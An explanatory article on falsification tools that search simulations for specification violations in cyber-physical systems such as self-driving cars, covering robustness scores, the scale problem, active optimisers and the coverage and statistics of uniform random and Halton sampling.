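# Passive and Active Samplers for Finding Specification Violations in Cyber-Physical Systems

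## What does a falsification tool do?

A falsification tool is software that searches for a simulation run in which a cyber-physical system violates its specification. A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software and physical parts affect each other over time, such as a car, aircraft, robot or pacemaker. A specification is a requirement on the system's behaviour over time. For example, a car must stay below some speed for the first 20 seconds, or two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A test case that produces a violation is called a counterexample.

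A proof that no counterexample exists would be more valuable than any amount of searching, but engineers can seldom get one. Formal verification, which seeks such a proof mathematically, must account for every possible execution, so it often scales poorly to large problems (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state is also undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Proof therefore works only for relatively simple systems or under special constraints (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024, *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*), and a car steered by a large neural network is rarely simple enough.

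Testing the real machine can also be dangerous, for example when an autopilot is unfinished, and serious failures are so rare that ordinary use hardly ever reveals them. Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to do this. Crashing a simulated car uses only computing time, so it can be done any number of times. But a counterexample found in simulation is strictly a fact about the model, so engineers still have to check that the real machine fails in the same way.

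Falsification also has a narrow goal, to find any violation of the specification. Corso and colleagues distinguish it from two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A falsification tool can therefore succeed by returning a scene that hardly any driver will ever meet.

### The loop, step by step

A falsification tool treats the system as a black box. It sets the inputs and examines the outputs without needing to know what happens in between. Given a specification ψ, it looks for a test case x such that f(x), the run that the simulator produces from x, violates ψ.

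*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the whole procedure on a road scene, using a toolkit built at the University of California, Berkeley. A self-driving car approaches a disabled car and traffic cones blocking the road. At first its controller uses a conventional line detector to keep to the lane, while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones from the camera image. Once the estimate falls below 15 metres, the car starts to change lanes, and it returns to lane-keeping after passing the cones. The specification requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot during the lane change.

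The search starts from a parameter space, the set of test cases the tool may try, with one dimension per adjustable number or choice. Here the researchers varied the starting positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the self-driving car. *Basic Usage* in the VerifAI guide gives a version of this space with thirteen dimensions. Two are cruising speed, which runs from 10 to 20, and reaction time, which runs from 0.7 to 1.0. One shifts the car's starting position and another rotates the disabled car. Three set the disabled car's colour, three move the cones by up to 0.25 in either direction, and three each select one of five settings for the cones. A space of camera images would have one or more dimensions per pixel. Every point in the thirteen-dimensional space describes a scene that somebody could in principle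 set up on a road.

The sampler then picks a point from this space as the next test case. A passive sampler ignores the results of earlier simulations, while an active sampler uses them to choose the next point. Uniform random sampling is the simplest passive method, and Bayesian optimisation is a well-known active one. Dreossi and colleagues class simulated annealing as passive, but VerifAI's later documentation page *Search Techniques* lists it as active.

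The tool then sends the chosen values to a simulator, in this case the robotics simulator Webots. The simulator builds the scene, simulates the car driving through it and returns a trajectory, the record of what happened at each moment. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, one run covers about 16 seconds of simulated time. It may take longer in real time because the computer has to render the images and pass them through the network.

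A monitor checks each trajectory against the specification. Engineers usually write the specification in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals change over time, so that a program can evaluate it. The monitor can return a plain yes or no, but most tools also compute the robustness, a number that measures by how much the run satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) the specification. An active sampler needs a score like this to learn from. VerifAI makes the monitor optional for passive samplers, because they choose the next scene without using its results. Without a monitor, though, the tool can produce scenes but cannot identify which of them are counterexamples.

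VerifAI stores each counterexample as a row in an error table, with one column per dimension of the parameter space, and can keep the harmless test cases in a second table. The sampler then picks the next point, and the cycle repeats. Some searches end at the first counterexample. Others run a set number of simulations, which is more useful when an engineer wants to know what the failures have in common. For example, Dreossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, and the controller failed in 38 of them. With that many rows, standard statistics can find the directions in which the failures vary or the settings that recur most often. Developers can also add misclassified images to a network's training data.

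In the cone scene, the tool found that the neural network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The controller therefore began the lane change too late, and the self-driving car hit the disabled one. A tester who thought only about distances and speeds would probably have missed this. But if the three numbers in the documentation's colour range are intensities of red, green and blue, as they appear to be, the range includes orange and nearby browns and leaves out white, silver, black and blue, so those limits had already narrowed the search towards the failure. Dreossi and colleagues write that active samplers found such scenes efficiently, but for this case they give no count of simulations and no passive search for comparison.

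### Turning a signal into a few numbers

In the cone scene, the tool sets everything before the run begins. Many systems also take an input that changes during the run, such as the pressure of a driver's foot on the accelerator. A sampler cannot choose the infinitely many values of such a signal, so it usually chooses values only at a few fixed times, called control points, and builds the rest of the signal from those.

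*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard benchmark, a model of a car with an automatic transmission. A run lasts 50 seconds. The throttle can take any value from 0 to 100 and the brake any value from 0 to 325. With seven evenly spaced control points for the throttle and three for the brake, a test case is a list of ten numbers. The specification is G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), which means that the speed must be at most 120 at every moment from 0 to 20 seconds.

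The list (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) sets full throttle at the first three control points, no throttle afterwards, and no brake. The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle starts to close shortly before the 20-second mark. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20-second window, so the specification holds, even though the car passes 120 soon after. With all seven throttle values at 100, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so that list is a counterexample.

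A tool has to interpolate between control points. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes three ready-made ways of doing so: holding each value constant until the next point, drawing straight lines, or fitting a smooth curve. Starting conditions add further dimensions to the search. In a room-heating example, *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) searched over the initial temperatures of ten rooms and four control points of one input signal, fourteen numbers in all, and found a run in which a room became colder than the specification allowed.

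The number and spacing of control points limit which failures a tool can find. A signal with three control points cannot represent a driver who stamps on the brake, lets go and stamps again within two seconds. If only such a driver can make the car fail, no sampler will find the failure. Adding control points lets the tool express more signals, but each point adds a dimension to the search.

### The main toolkits

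VerifAI focuses on systems that contain machine learning. Its users can list the parameter space by hand, as in the cone example, or write it in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes with random variation. Dreossi and colleagues used a short Scenic program to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, between a self-driving car and a human-driven car turning left. The program places each car in its lane with a little random variation, so each run produces a new version of the scene. PyPI, the Python package index, lists new releases of both tools in May 2026.

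S-TaLiRo, a toolbox for the engineering software Matlab, searches for the run with the lowest robustness. Ψ-TaLiRo, also written PSY-TaLiRo, is its Python counterpart and lets users swap in their own simulators, monitors and samplers (which it calls optimizers). Breach is another toolbox for Matlab and its companion Simulink, the usual software for modelling car and aircraft controllers. Verimag's *Breach* page lists monitoring, test generation and falsification by optimisation among the toolbox's functions.

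### How researchers measure a search

Most published comparisons follow the conventions of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify cyber-physical systems. Under the rules in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each tool repeats its search ten times for every specification, because most samplers involve chance. Each search can use at most 1,500 simulations, a limit called the simulation budget. The report gives the falsification rate, which is the number of the ten searches that found a counterexample, and the mean and median number of simulations those successful searches needed.

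Tools are compared by the number of simulations they use, for two reasons. Participants run their tools on their own computers, with different hardware and versions of Matlab, so clock times would partly reflect those differences. Also, with realistic models, the simulator usually takes up most of the time. Khandait and colleagues mention a class of industrial models that need hours for one run. At two hours each, 1,500 simulations would take 125 days. However, counting simulations favors samplers that compute for a long time between them, and for a model that runs in a fraction of a second, the tool that needs the fewest simulations may not be the fastest.

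The mean number of simulations leaves out failed searches, so it can be very misleading on its own. One competition specification requires each of five cars in a column to keep more than a set distance from the next. With one of the competition's two input formats, a tool called ATheNA needed an average of 46.7 simulations in its successful searches, compared with 396.7 for uniform random sampling. But ATheNA succeeded in only three searches out of ten, while uniform random sampling succeeded in six. If every failed search used its full 1,500 simulations, ATheNA used more simulations per search on average, about 1,064 compared with about 838 for uniform random sampling.

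The input format can matter as much as the sampler. Another specification for the automatic transmission says that whenever the car shifts into first gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. When the competition let participants choose how to build their input signals, uniform random sampling found a violation in one search out of ten, after 923 simulations. For the same car and specification, but with the prescribed format, in which each signal stays constant between jumps, it found one in all ten, after 20.5 simulations on average. Falsification rates from two papers that use different control points are therefore hard to compare.

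Anyone with the model can check a counterexample by running it again, and the competition's organisers do this for most submitted results. A search that ends without a counterexample can't be checked this way and proves nothing by itself. For example, uniform random sampling failed to break the speed limit of 120 in all ten searches, up to 15,000 simulations in total, although flooring the accelerator for the whole run is enough to break it. More simulations without a failure raise confidence, as Corso and colleagues note, but how much depends on which parts of the parameter space the sampler has tried. When S-TaLiRo runs out of time, it returns the run with the lowest robustness so that an engineer can examine the nearest miss.

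## How is a specification turned into a score, and when does the score mislead?

Most published comparisons use specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL). The simplest formulas compare a signal with a number, as in speed ≤ 120. Larger formulas combine these using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", along with operators over time intervals. G[0,20] means "at every moment from now until 20 seconds from now", and F[0,20] means "at some moment" in that interval. Some authors write G as a square, read "always", and F as a diamond, read "eventually".

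Operators can be nested. Khandait and colleagues list the specification G[0,70] F[0,30] (gap ≥ 15) for the competition's model of five cars in a column, where the gap is the distance between the fourth and fifth cars. For every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap must be at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds.

A run either satisfies such a formula or violates it. A monitor can also compute a robustness value, ρ, by starting from the margins in the smallest formulas and combining them by fixed rules. The table gives the standard rules as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues present them.

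| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| if A then B | the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| G[a,b] A | the smallest value of ρ(A) in the time window |
| F[a,b] A | the largest value of ρ(A) in the time window |

In the five-car example, the monitor finds the largest gap in each 30-second stretch, subtracts 15, and keeps the smallest result. If the largest gap in the worst stretch is 12, the robustness is −3.

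The sign of the score shows whether the run satisfies the specification, except that a score of zero is inconclusive. A car that peaks at exactly 120 scores zero under both "at most 120" and "below 120" (the competition's wording), but it satisfies only the first.

### The speed limit, worked through

The specification G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), which the competition labels AT1, applies to a car with automatic transmission. At each moment the margin is 120 minus the speed, and the robustness is the smallest margin in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at only the first three control points, the car reaches 82.5 after 8.3 seconds, a margin of 37.5. At 20 seconds its speed is 119.6 and the margin is at its smallest, so the robustness is about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2.

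Robustness is 0.4 for the near miss and 120 for a run in which the car never left its parking space, whereas a yes/no verdict would be the same for both. The difference in robustness gives an active sampler a direction to follow. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which it calls hill climbing although the aim is to lower the score. The tool uses all the test cases and scores so far to propose another that should score lower.

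Searching for inputs that lower robustness can work very well on the speed limit. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, let the throttle and brake jump every five seconds and ran each method ten times. Uniform random sampling never found a violation, even with 10,000 simulations per search. A very simple hill climber, which changes some inputs at random and keeps the change unless robustness rises, found one every time, after 102 simulations on average. CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser, also found one every time, after 483 on average. It draws a group of test cases from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. However, some tools that use robustness never found a violation of this limit in the 2026 competition.

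The score for a whole run comes from one signal at one moment, in this case the speed at 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call that moment the critical time. Their tool uses a large language model to propose test cases and gives it the score, the critical time, and the signal values at that time. They compared four versions of the prompt, and the one with the critical time did best overall.

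### Flat regions and local minima

Many different runs get the same score because each run is reduced to a single number. In the ten-number version of the speed-limit problem, the throttle values at 41.7 and 50 seconds cannot affect how fast the car goes in the first 20 seconds, so a sampler that changes only those two values always gets the same score. This does little harm, because other dimensions still affect the score.

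Signals that move in steps cause more trouble. One of Ernst and Fejlek's specifications forbids any run that does all of the following: exceed a speed of 50 in the first 10 seconds, be in first gear at some point in the next 10, and be in fourth gear at some point in the 10 after that. By the rules above, its robustness is the largest of these numbers:

- 50 minus the top speed in the first window
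- the lowest gear in the second window minus 2
- 3 minus the highest gear in the third window

Suppose that the car reaches 70, never drops below third gear in the second window, and finishes in fourth. The numbers are −20, 1 and −1, so the robustness is 1. If the driver brakes harder, the robustness stays at 1 until the gearbox shifts down into second, when it falls to 0. The car violates the specification only when it reaches first. Between those shifts the score is constant, so it can't guide a search toward a violation.

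CMA-ES failed in all ten searches on this specification, usually stopping almost immediately because neighbouring test cases all scored the same. The simple hill climber succeeded in six, with up to 2,500 simulations per search. It accepts changes that leave robustness unchanged, which probably let it move through regions where the score was constant.

A search can also get stuck at a local minimum, a test case that scores lower than all its neighbours even though lower scores exist elsewhere. Ernst and Fejlek give the example G[0,29](rpm < 4770 or G[0,1](rpm > 1000)), where rpm is the engine speed in revolutions per minute. To violate this specification, the engine has to reach 4,770 rpm and then fall to 1,000 rpm within a second.

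If the engine speed only rises during a run, the score at each moment is the larger of 4770 − rpm and rpm − 1000. This larger value is smallest at 2,885 rpm, where both are 1,885, so every such run that passes 2,885 rpm scores 1,885, however high the engine speed goes afterwards. A sudden fall in engine speed improves the score. But ordinary gear changes produce moderate falls, and a sampler may keep refining those without getting any closer to the much sharper fall that a violation requires.

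CMA-ES found a counterexample from 12 of 50 random starting points. In the larger comparison in the same paper it succeeded in six out of ten searches, so the success rate depends on the set-up, luck or both. Ernst and Fejlek then used "and" to add a second condition, about vehicle speed, to the formula. The original counterexample still violated the new formula, but CMA-ES no longer found it in any run. The score of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two conditions' scores. In an ordinary run, the speed condition is tens away from being violated and the engine condition is more than a thousand away, so the combined score mostly reflected the speed condition.

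### The scale problem

Researchers call this masking of one signal by another the scale problem. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the specification G[0,30](if rpm > 4000 then speed > 20): whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm, the car must be moving faster than 20. At each moment the robustness is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. Here it is for a few made-up moments:

| Engine (rpm) | Speed | 4000 − rpm | speed − 20 | Robustness |
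|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 21 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3,900 | 21 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4,100 | 60 | −100 | 40 | 40 |
| 4,100 | 15 | −100 | −5 | −5 |

The first two moments score the same, although the car in the second is going barely fast enough. The car's speed has no effect on the score until the engine is very close to 4,000 rpm. A sampler will therefore raise the engine speed without keeping the car slow, but a violation requires both.

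The choice of units also changes the score. If an engineer records engine speed in revolutions per hour, the limit becomes 240,000 and the robustness of the second moment becomes 60,000. The same runs still violate the specification, but an optimiser may take much longer to find one.

Specifications of this kind are common. According to Zhang and colleagues, most specifications in industrial practice are "if … then" formulas, which say that some trigger must always lead to some countermeasure. They also point out that replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as multiplication and addition, doesn't remove the problem.

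The obvious remedy is to rescale the signals to similar sizes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the specification G[0,30](speed < limit and rpm < 4780). They multiplied the speed signal in the model and the limit in the formula by various factors, and ran the toolbox Breach 30 times on each version with CMA-ES as the optimiser. The table averages the results over the five highest speed limits, 133 to 137. Its last column shows their own method, which uses the same optimiser.

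| Speed multiplied by | Breach: successful searches out of 30 | Bandit method: successful searches out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying the speed by 10 brings it closest in size to the engine signal, but it nearly eliminates Breach's successes. No test case can push the engine past its limit of 4,780 rpm in this model, so a test can only break the formula through the speed. Suppose the car is doing 125 against a limit of 136 while the engine is at 4,700 rpm. The margins are 11 and 80, and "and" takes the smaller one, so the optimiser works on speed. After rescaling, the margins are 110 and 80, so the optimiser works on the engine limit, which it can never break.

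Dividing the speed by 100 has the opposite effect, and plain Breach then does as well as the bandit method. But to choose this scale, an engineer would need to know in advance which half of the formula can fail, and the search is run partly to find that out.

### Scoring one part of the formula at a time

The method in the last column avoids comparing the two margins. It treats the parts of the formula as arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler has to keep trying machines to learn which pays best, while losing as little as possible on poor ones. (Some samplers treat regions of the parameter space as the arms instead.)

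For a formula of the form G(A and B), the algorithm picks one part, A or B, in each round. The optimiser then proposes a test case using only the earlier results for that part, the simulator runs it, and the monitor computes the robustness of that part alone. If the value is negative, the search ends, because violating either part violates the whole formula.

The choice between A and B depends on a reward that Zhang and colleagues call the hill-climbing gain:

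gain = (highest robustness so far − latest robustness) / highest robustness so far

If the search has brought the speed margin down from 40 to 10, the gain is 0.75. If it has brought the engine margin from 800 to 600, the gain is 0.25. Measured per hour, the engine margin would have gone from 48,000 to 36,000, and the gain would still be 0.25, because the units cancel. In the better of the two versions they tested, the algorithm picks the part with the highest value of

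gain + c √(2 ln(k − 1) / N)

where k is the number of the current round, N is how often the algorithm has picked that part, and c is a constant. The second term is large for a part that has had few tries, so the algorithm returns to it now and then even if its gain is low.

Specifications with "or" or "if … then" need an extra step, because a violation requires both parts to fail at the same moment. When the algorithm works on one part, the monitor measures that part only at moments when the other fails. In the example with the 4,000 rpm trigger, it would measure the car's speed only while the engine is above 4,000 rpm. This works if each part is easy to break separately, but if the engine rarely goes above 4,000 rpm, there is almost nothing to measure.

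The bandit method also beat Breach on 60 versions of 11 specifications that the researchers had not rescaled. Its advantage was much smaller on one fuel-control specification, where it succeeded in an average of 16.4 out of 30 searches across five versions, compared with 14.4 for Breach. A specification can remain hard even after the scale problem is removed. The method handles only two parts joined by one "and" or "or", and many real specifications have more.

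ForeSee, a tool in the yearly competition, extends the idea to larger formulas. Khandait and colleagues describe its score, QB-robustness, as a combination of ordinary robustness and yes/no verdicts. ForeSee follows one path down the formula, choosing one part at each "and" or "or". It computes a number for the chosen part and only a verdict for the others. At an "or", if one of the other parts already holds, that moment cannot be a violation and the score is infinite. Otherwise the score is the robustness of the chosen part. At an "and", if one of the others fails, the run is already a counterexample. ForeSee therefore never compares an engine speed with a vehicle speed, and the score's sign still agrees with the verdict.

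Some paths guide the search much better than others, and ForeSee looks for them using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It picks a path, runs CMA-ES on it for ten generations, and records how far the score fell. Later rounds favour the branches where the score fell furthest, but also give some preference to branches that have had few tries.

ForeSee's developers ran ForeSee and Breach 30 times each on 30 specifications, and ForeSee had the higher falsification rate on 25 of them. It did much worse on one specification where every part had to fail and each was hard to break. No path was better than the others, so the simulations it used to compare them were wasted.

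### Searching without robustness

Ernst and Fejlek drop robustness from the search altogether. Their algorithm, Output Space Exploration, tries to produce runs that differ from one another, and uses the specification only to check whether a run violates it. It keeps a library of past runs and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random target, such as "speed 90 at 12 seconds", from a range somewhat wider than the values seen so far. Some targets combine two or three such points.
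2. Find the run in the library that comes closest to the target.
3. Change some of that run's inputs at random.
4. Simulate the result and add it to the library.

A run that behaves unlike the others is the closest run to a large share of the possible targets, so the algorithm picks it often and explores further from it. This tendency is the Voronoi bias in the paper's title. Output Space Exploration still counts as an active sampler because its choices depend on earlier simulations, though it uses their output signals instead of the score.

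Output Space Exploration succeeded in nine of ten searches on the specification with the gears, where CMA-ES failed in all ten. A random walk that changed the inputs in the same way, but without targets, succeeded in all ten, so the targets don't explain the success there. They did matter for the speed limit of 120, because reaching an extreme speed takes many small steps in the same direction. Output Space Exploration broke the limit in all ten searches and the random walk in three.

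The table shows how many searches succeeded across all 40 specifications for the automatic transmission and all 18 for the five cars, with ten searches per specification.

| Method | Uses robustness to search | Transmission (of 400) | Five cars (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | no | 237 | 36 |
| Random sampling that favours extreme inputs | no | 359 | 179 |
| Output Space Exploration | no | 385 | 175 |
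| Simple hill climbing | yes | 382 | 129 |

Simple hill climbing did best of the three robustness-guided optimisers in the experiment, but the methods had unequal budgets. Hill climbing could use up to 2,500 simulations on each specification, while each of the other methods had 10,000 to share across all of a model's specifications, because the monitor can check one run against every formula. An engineer testing only one specification would not benefit from that sharing. Ernst and Fejlek also chose which output signal to explore after trying the alternatives on the same benchmarks. The choice mattered for the transmission, where the simplest version of their algorithm succeeded 376 times when it explored speed and 339 times when it explored gears.

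Passive samplers such as uniform random sampling need only the yes/no verdict, and only to recognise a counterexample. The score plays no part in choosing the next test case, so flat regions, local minima and badly matched units cannot mislead them. If an engineer switches to revolutions per hour, or adds a condition that no run can break, a passive sampler tries the same test cases and finds the same failures. It also gets no help when the score is a good guide, which is why uniform random sampling could run 10,000 simulations without finding a violation of the speed limit, when a simple hill climber needed about a hundred.

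## How do uniform random and Halton sampling cover the space, and how many simulations do they need?

Uniform random sampling gives every point of the parameter space the same chance of being the next test case, regardless of earlier simulation results. Its performance on a specification therefore depends only on the violating fraction p, the share of the parameter space, by volume, whose test cases are counterexamples.

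Each simulation misses the violating region with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so n simulations all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and

chance of at least one counterexample in n simulations = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Let W be the average number of simulations needed to find the first counterexample. The search always runs at least one simulation. With probability 1 − p, that simulation finds no counterexample, and the search still needs W more on average. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

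The table applies both formulas to the yearly competition's budget of 1,500 simulations.

| Violating fraction p | Average wait, 1/p | Chance of a counterexample within 1,500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 200 | over 99.9% |
| 0.002 | 500 | 95.0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 77.7% |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 52.8% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 13.9% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1.5% |

With this budget, sampling can reliably find violations only if they occupy a fraction of at least about 0.002 of the space. If they occupy a fraction p, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/p simulations, three times the average number needed.

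Neither formula depends on the number of dimensions. Adding a dimension that has no effect on the outcome leaves p unchanged, so uniform random sampling needs no more simulations. It needs more only if a violation also requires particular values in the added dimension, because p then shrinks.

The formulas can also be used to estimate p from results. In the competition results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, uniform random sampling took 7.6 simulations on average to violate an engine-speed limit for the automatic transmission, so p is about 13%. Another specification, which limits vehicle speed under a condition on engine speed, took 251.3, so its p is about 0.4%. When some searches find nothing, this method overestimates p because the average covers only the successful searches. On one gear-change specification, three of ten searches succeeded, after 932 simulations on average,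 which would put p at about 0.1%. Including the seven failed searches, which used 1,500 simulations each, gives three counterexamples in about 13,300 simulations, so p is about 0.02% and finding a counterexample takes about 4,400 simulations on average.

Uniform random sampling also has no settings to tune, as *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) points out. Because no draw depends on an earlier result, a tool can generate all its test cases beforehand and run them in parallel, which *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) calls perfect scaling. With 100 computers, 1,500 simulations of two hours each take 30 hours instead of 125 days. A sampler that waits for each result before choosing the next test case cannot split its work this way.

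### The cart-pole test

The pole-balancing controller failed in 38 of the 1,000 VerifAI simulations in which Dreossi and colleagues varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. If the settings were sampled uniformly at random, p is about 3.8%, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 3% to 5%. At 3.8%, random sampling would take 26 simulations on average to find a failure, and 78 would give a 95% chance of finding one. An active sampler that found a failure on its first simulation would save only about 25 simulations on average.

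The settings may not have come from uniform random sampling. The paper's figure caption describes them as randomly sampled, but its main text describes a search guided by the reward function used to train the controller. A guided search would probably produce a higher share of failures than p, so the wait under uniform random sampling could be longer than 26 simulations.

### What a search without counterexamples can establish

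Suppose that n simulations produce no violation. For a given p this happens with probability (1 − p)^n, so the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If p were any larger, fewer than one search in twenty would run n simulations without finding a violation.

After 300 clean simulations, p is below about 1%, and after 1,500 it is below about 0.2%. The competition's 15,000 clean simulations on the speed limit of 120 mean that violations fill less than about 0.02% of that parameter space. The full-throttle counterexample is compatible with this, because the bound never reaches zero. Bounding p below 0.01% takes 30,000 clean simulations, or almost seven years on one computer at two hours each.

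The bound requires independent simulations drawn from a stated distribution. An active sampler's simulations aren't independent because its choices depend on earlier results. If a hill climber runs 1,500 simulations around one local minimum, the results give a lot of information about that neighbourhood but hardly any about the rest of the space. Finding no violations may still be reassuring, but it doesn't make 3/1,500 a valid upper bound on p.

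The second condition determines what p describes. Under uniform random sampling, p is the failing share of the input box the engineer chose, and a driver who slams the pedals up and down at random counts as much as one who drives normally. Corso and colleagues explain that estimating the probability of failure in use requires a model of how likely each disturbance is in the real environment. With that model, a tool can concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate the probability through importance sampling, which weights each result to correct for how much more often the tool drew that case than the model would have. Without those weights, the share of an active sampler's simulations that fail mostly reflects how well the sampler searches.

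### Building a Halton sequence

Independent uniform draws leave clumps and gaps. If a tool divides a square into six equal boxes and draws six random points, the chance that every box gets one is 6!/6⁶, or about 1.5%. VerifAI's other passive sampler uses a Halton sequence, which John Halton introduced in 1960. The sequence follows a fixed rule that fills the space more evenly.

Kirk and Lemieux (2024), in *An improved Halton sequence for implementation in quasi-Monte Carlo methods*, give the definition. For one coordinate, pick a whole number as the base, write the index i of the point in that base, reverse the digits and put them after the point. For several coordinates, use a different prime number as the base for each. Here are the first eight points in two dimensions, with bases 2 and 3:

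| i | i in base 2 | Reversed | First coordinate | i in base 3 | Reversed | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 3/4 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 | 11 | 0.11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 5/8 | 12 | 0.21 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 3/8 | 20 | 0.02 | 2/9 |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 7/8 | 21 | 0.12 | 5/9 |
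| 8 | 1000 | 0.0001 | 1/16 | 22 | 0.22 | 8/9 |

The tool scales each coordinate to its parameter's range. In the traffic-cone scene, where cruising speed runs from 10 to 20 and reaction time from 0.7 to 1.0, the fifth point would be a speed of 16.25 and a reaction time of about 0.93.

Reversing the digits spreads the points evenly because the last digit of i, which changes at every step, becomes the most significant digit of the coordinate. In base 2 the points alternate between the two halves of the range, and in base 3 they cycle through the three thirds. Any six consecutive points therefore include exactly one in each of the six boxes formed by pairing a half of one coordinate with a third of the other. The remaining digits spread the points over finer boxes in the same way.

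A grid also covers the space evenly, but the engineer has to choose its spacing in advance. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses low-discrepancy sampling partly because a search can stop at any point and still have covered the space evenly. Grids also grow quickly with the number of dimensions, and three values for each of ten dimensions make 59,049 test cases.

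### What the low-discrepancy guarantee promises

Discrepancy measures how unevenly a set of points is spread. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with sides parallel to the axes, between the share of the points inside a box and the box's volume. Star discrepancy, a common variant, considers only boxes with one corner at the origin. In a talk, Dang (2018) gave a star discrepancy of 0.05 for 100 Halton points and 0.1 for 100 points from the C library's random number generator.

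If a set of test cases has a discrepancy of 0.05, every box that fills more than 5% of the space must contain at least one of them, because an empty box of that size would have a share of the space that exceeds its share of the tests by more than 0.05. The tests will therefore hit any violating region that contains such a box. For a Halton sequence in d dimensions, the discrepancy of the first n points is at most a constant times (log n)^d / n, according to *Uniform distribution of sequences of points and partitions* (2014). For random points, it shrinks only like 1/√n.

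The guarantee covers every box at once, but a falsification tool only has to hit the region that contains the violations, and the gain there is limited. If the region fills a fraction p of the space, n perfectly even points put n × p points in it on average, the same as n random points. The chance of hitting the region therefore can't exceed n × p, unless its location happens to fit the pattern of the points. With p = 0.001, 100 evenly spaced simulations have at most a 10% chance of hitting it, compared with 9.5% for random sampling. With 1,000 simulations, the limit is 100%, compared with 63%. Even spacing can at best halve the average number of simulations needed, from 1/p to 1/(2p), so very rare violations remain hard to find.

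### More dimensions

The guarantee weakens quickly as dimensions are added. In two dimensions, the first six Halton points fill every box of the coarsest division. A third dimension, in base 5, raises that number to 30, a fourth, in base 7, raises it to 210, and a fifth, in base 11, raises it to 2,310, which is more than the competition's budget. For the speed-limit problem, which has ten dimensions, it is about 6.5 billion.

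The formula for the bound behaves the same way. *Star Discrepancy Bounds of Double Infinite Matrices induced by Lacunary Systems* (2014) notes that (log n)^d / n only starts to shrink once n reaches e^d, which is about 22,000 for ten dimensions. At 1,500 simulations the expression is about 290,000, which is uninformative because a discrepancy can never exceed 1. The constant in front loosens the bound further, since it grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. *Low discrepancy sequences* (2015) concludes that Halton sequences are useful only in small dimensions. An uninformative bound doesn't prove that Halton points are badly spread in high dimensions, but they often are.

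Early Halton points line up in pairs of dimensions with large bases. The seventh and eighth dimensions use bases 17 and 19, so the first 16 points have the coordinates (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on up to (16/17, 16/19), which lie close to a diagonal line. Kirk and Lemieux plot the 26th and 27th dimensions, with bases 101 and 103, where the first 500 points still form a visibly line-like pattern. If the 26th dimension is the throttle at some moment and the 27th is the brake, the first test case with the throttle in its top tenth and the brake in its bottom tenth is number 4,232. Uniform random sampling takes 100 simulations on average to produce that combination.

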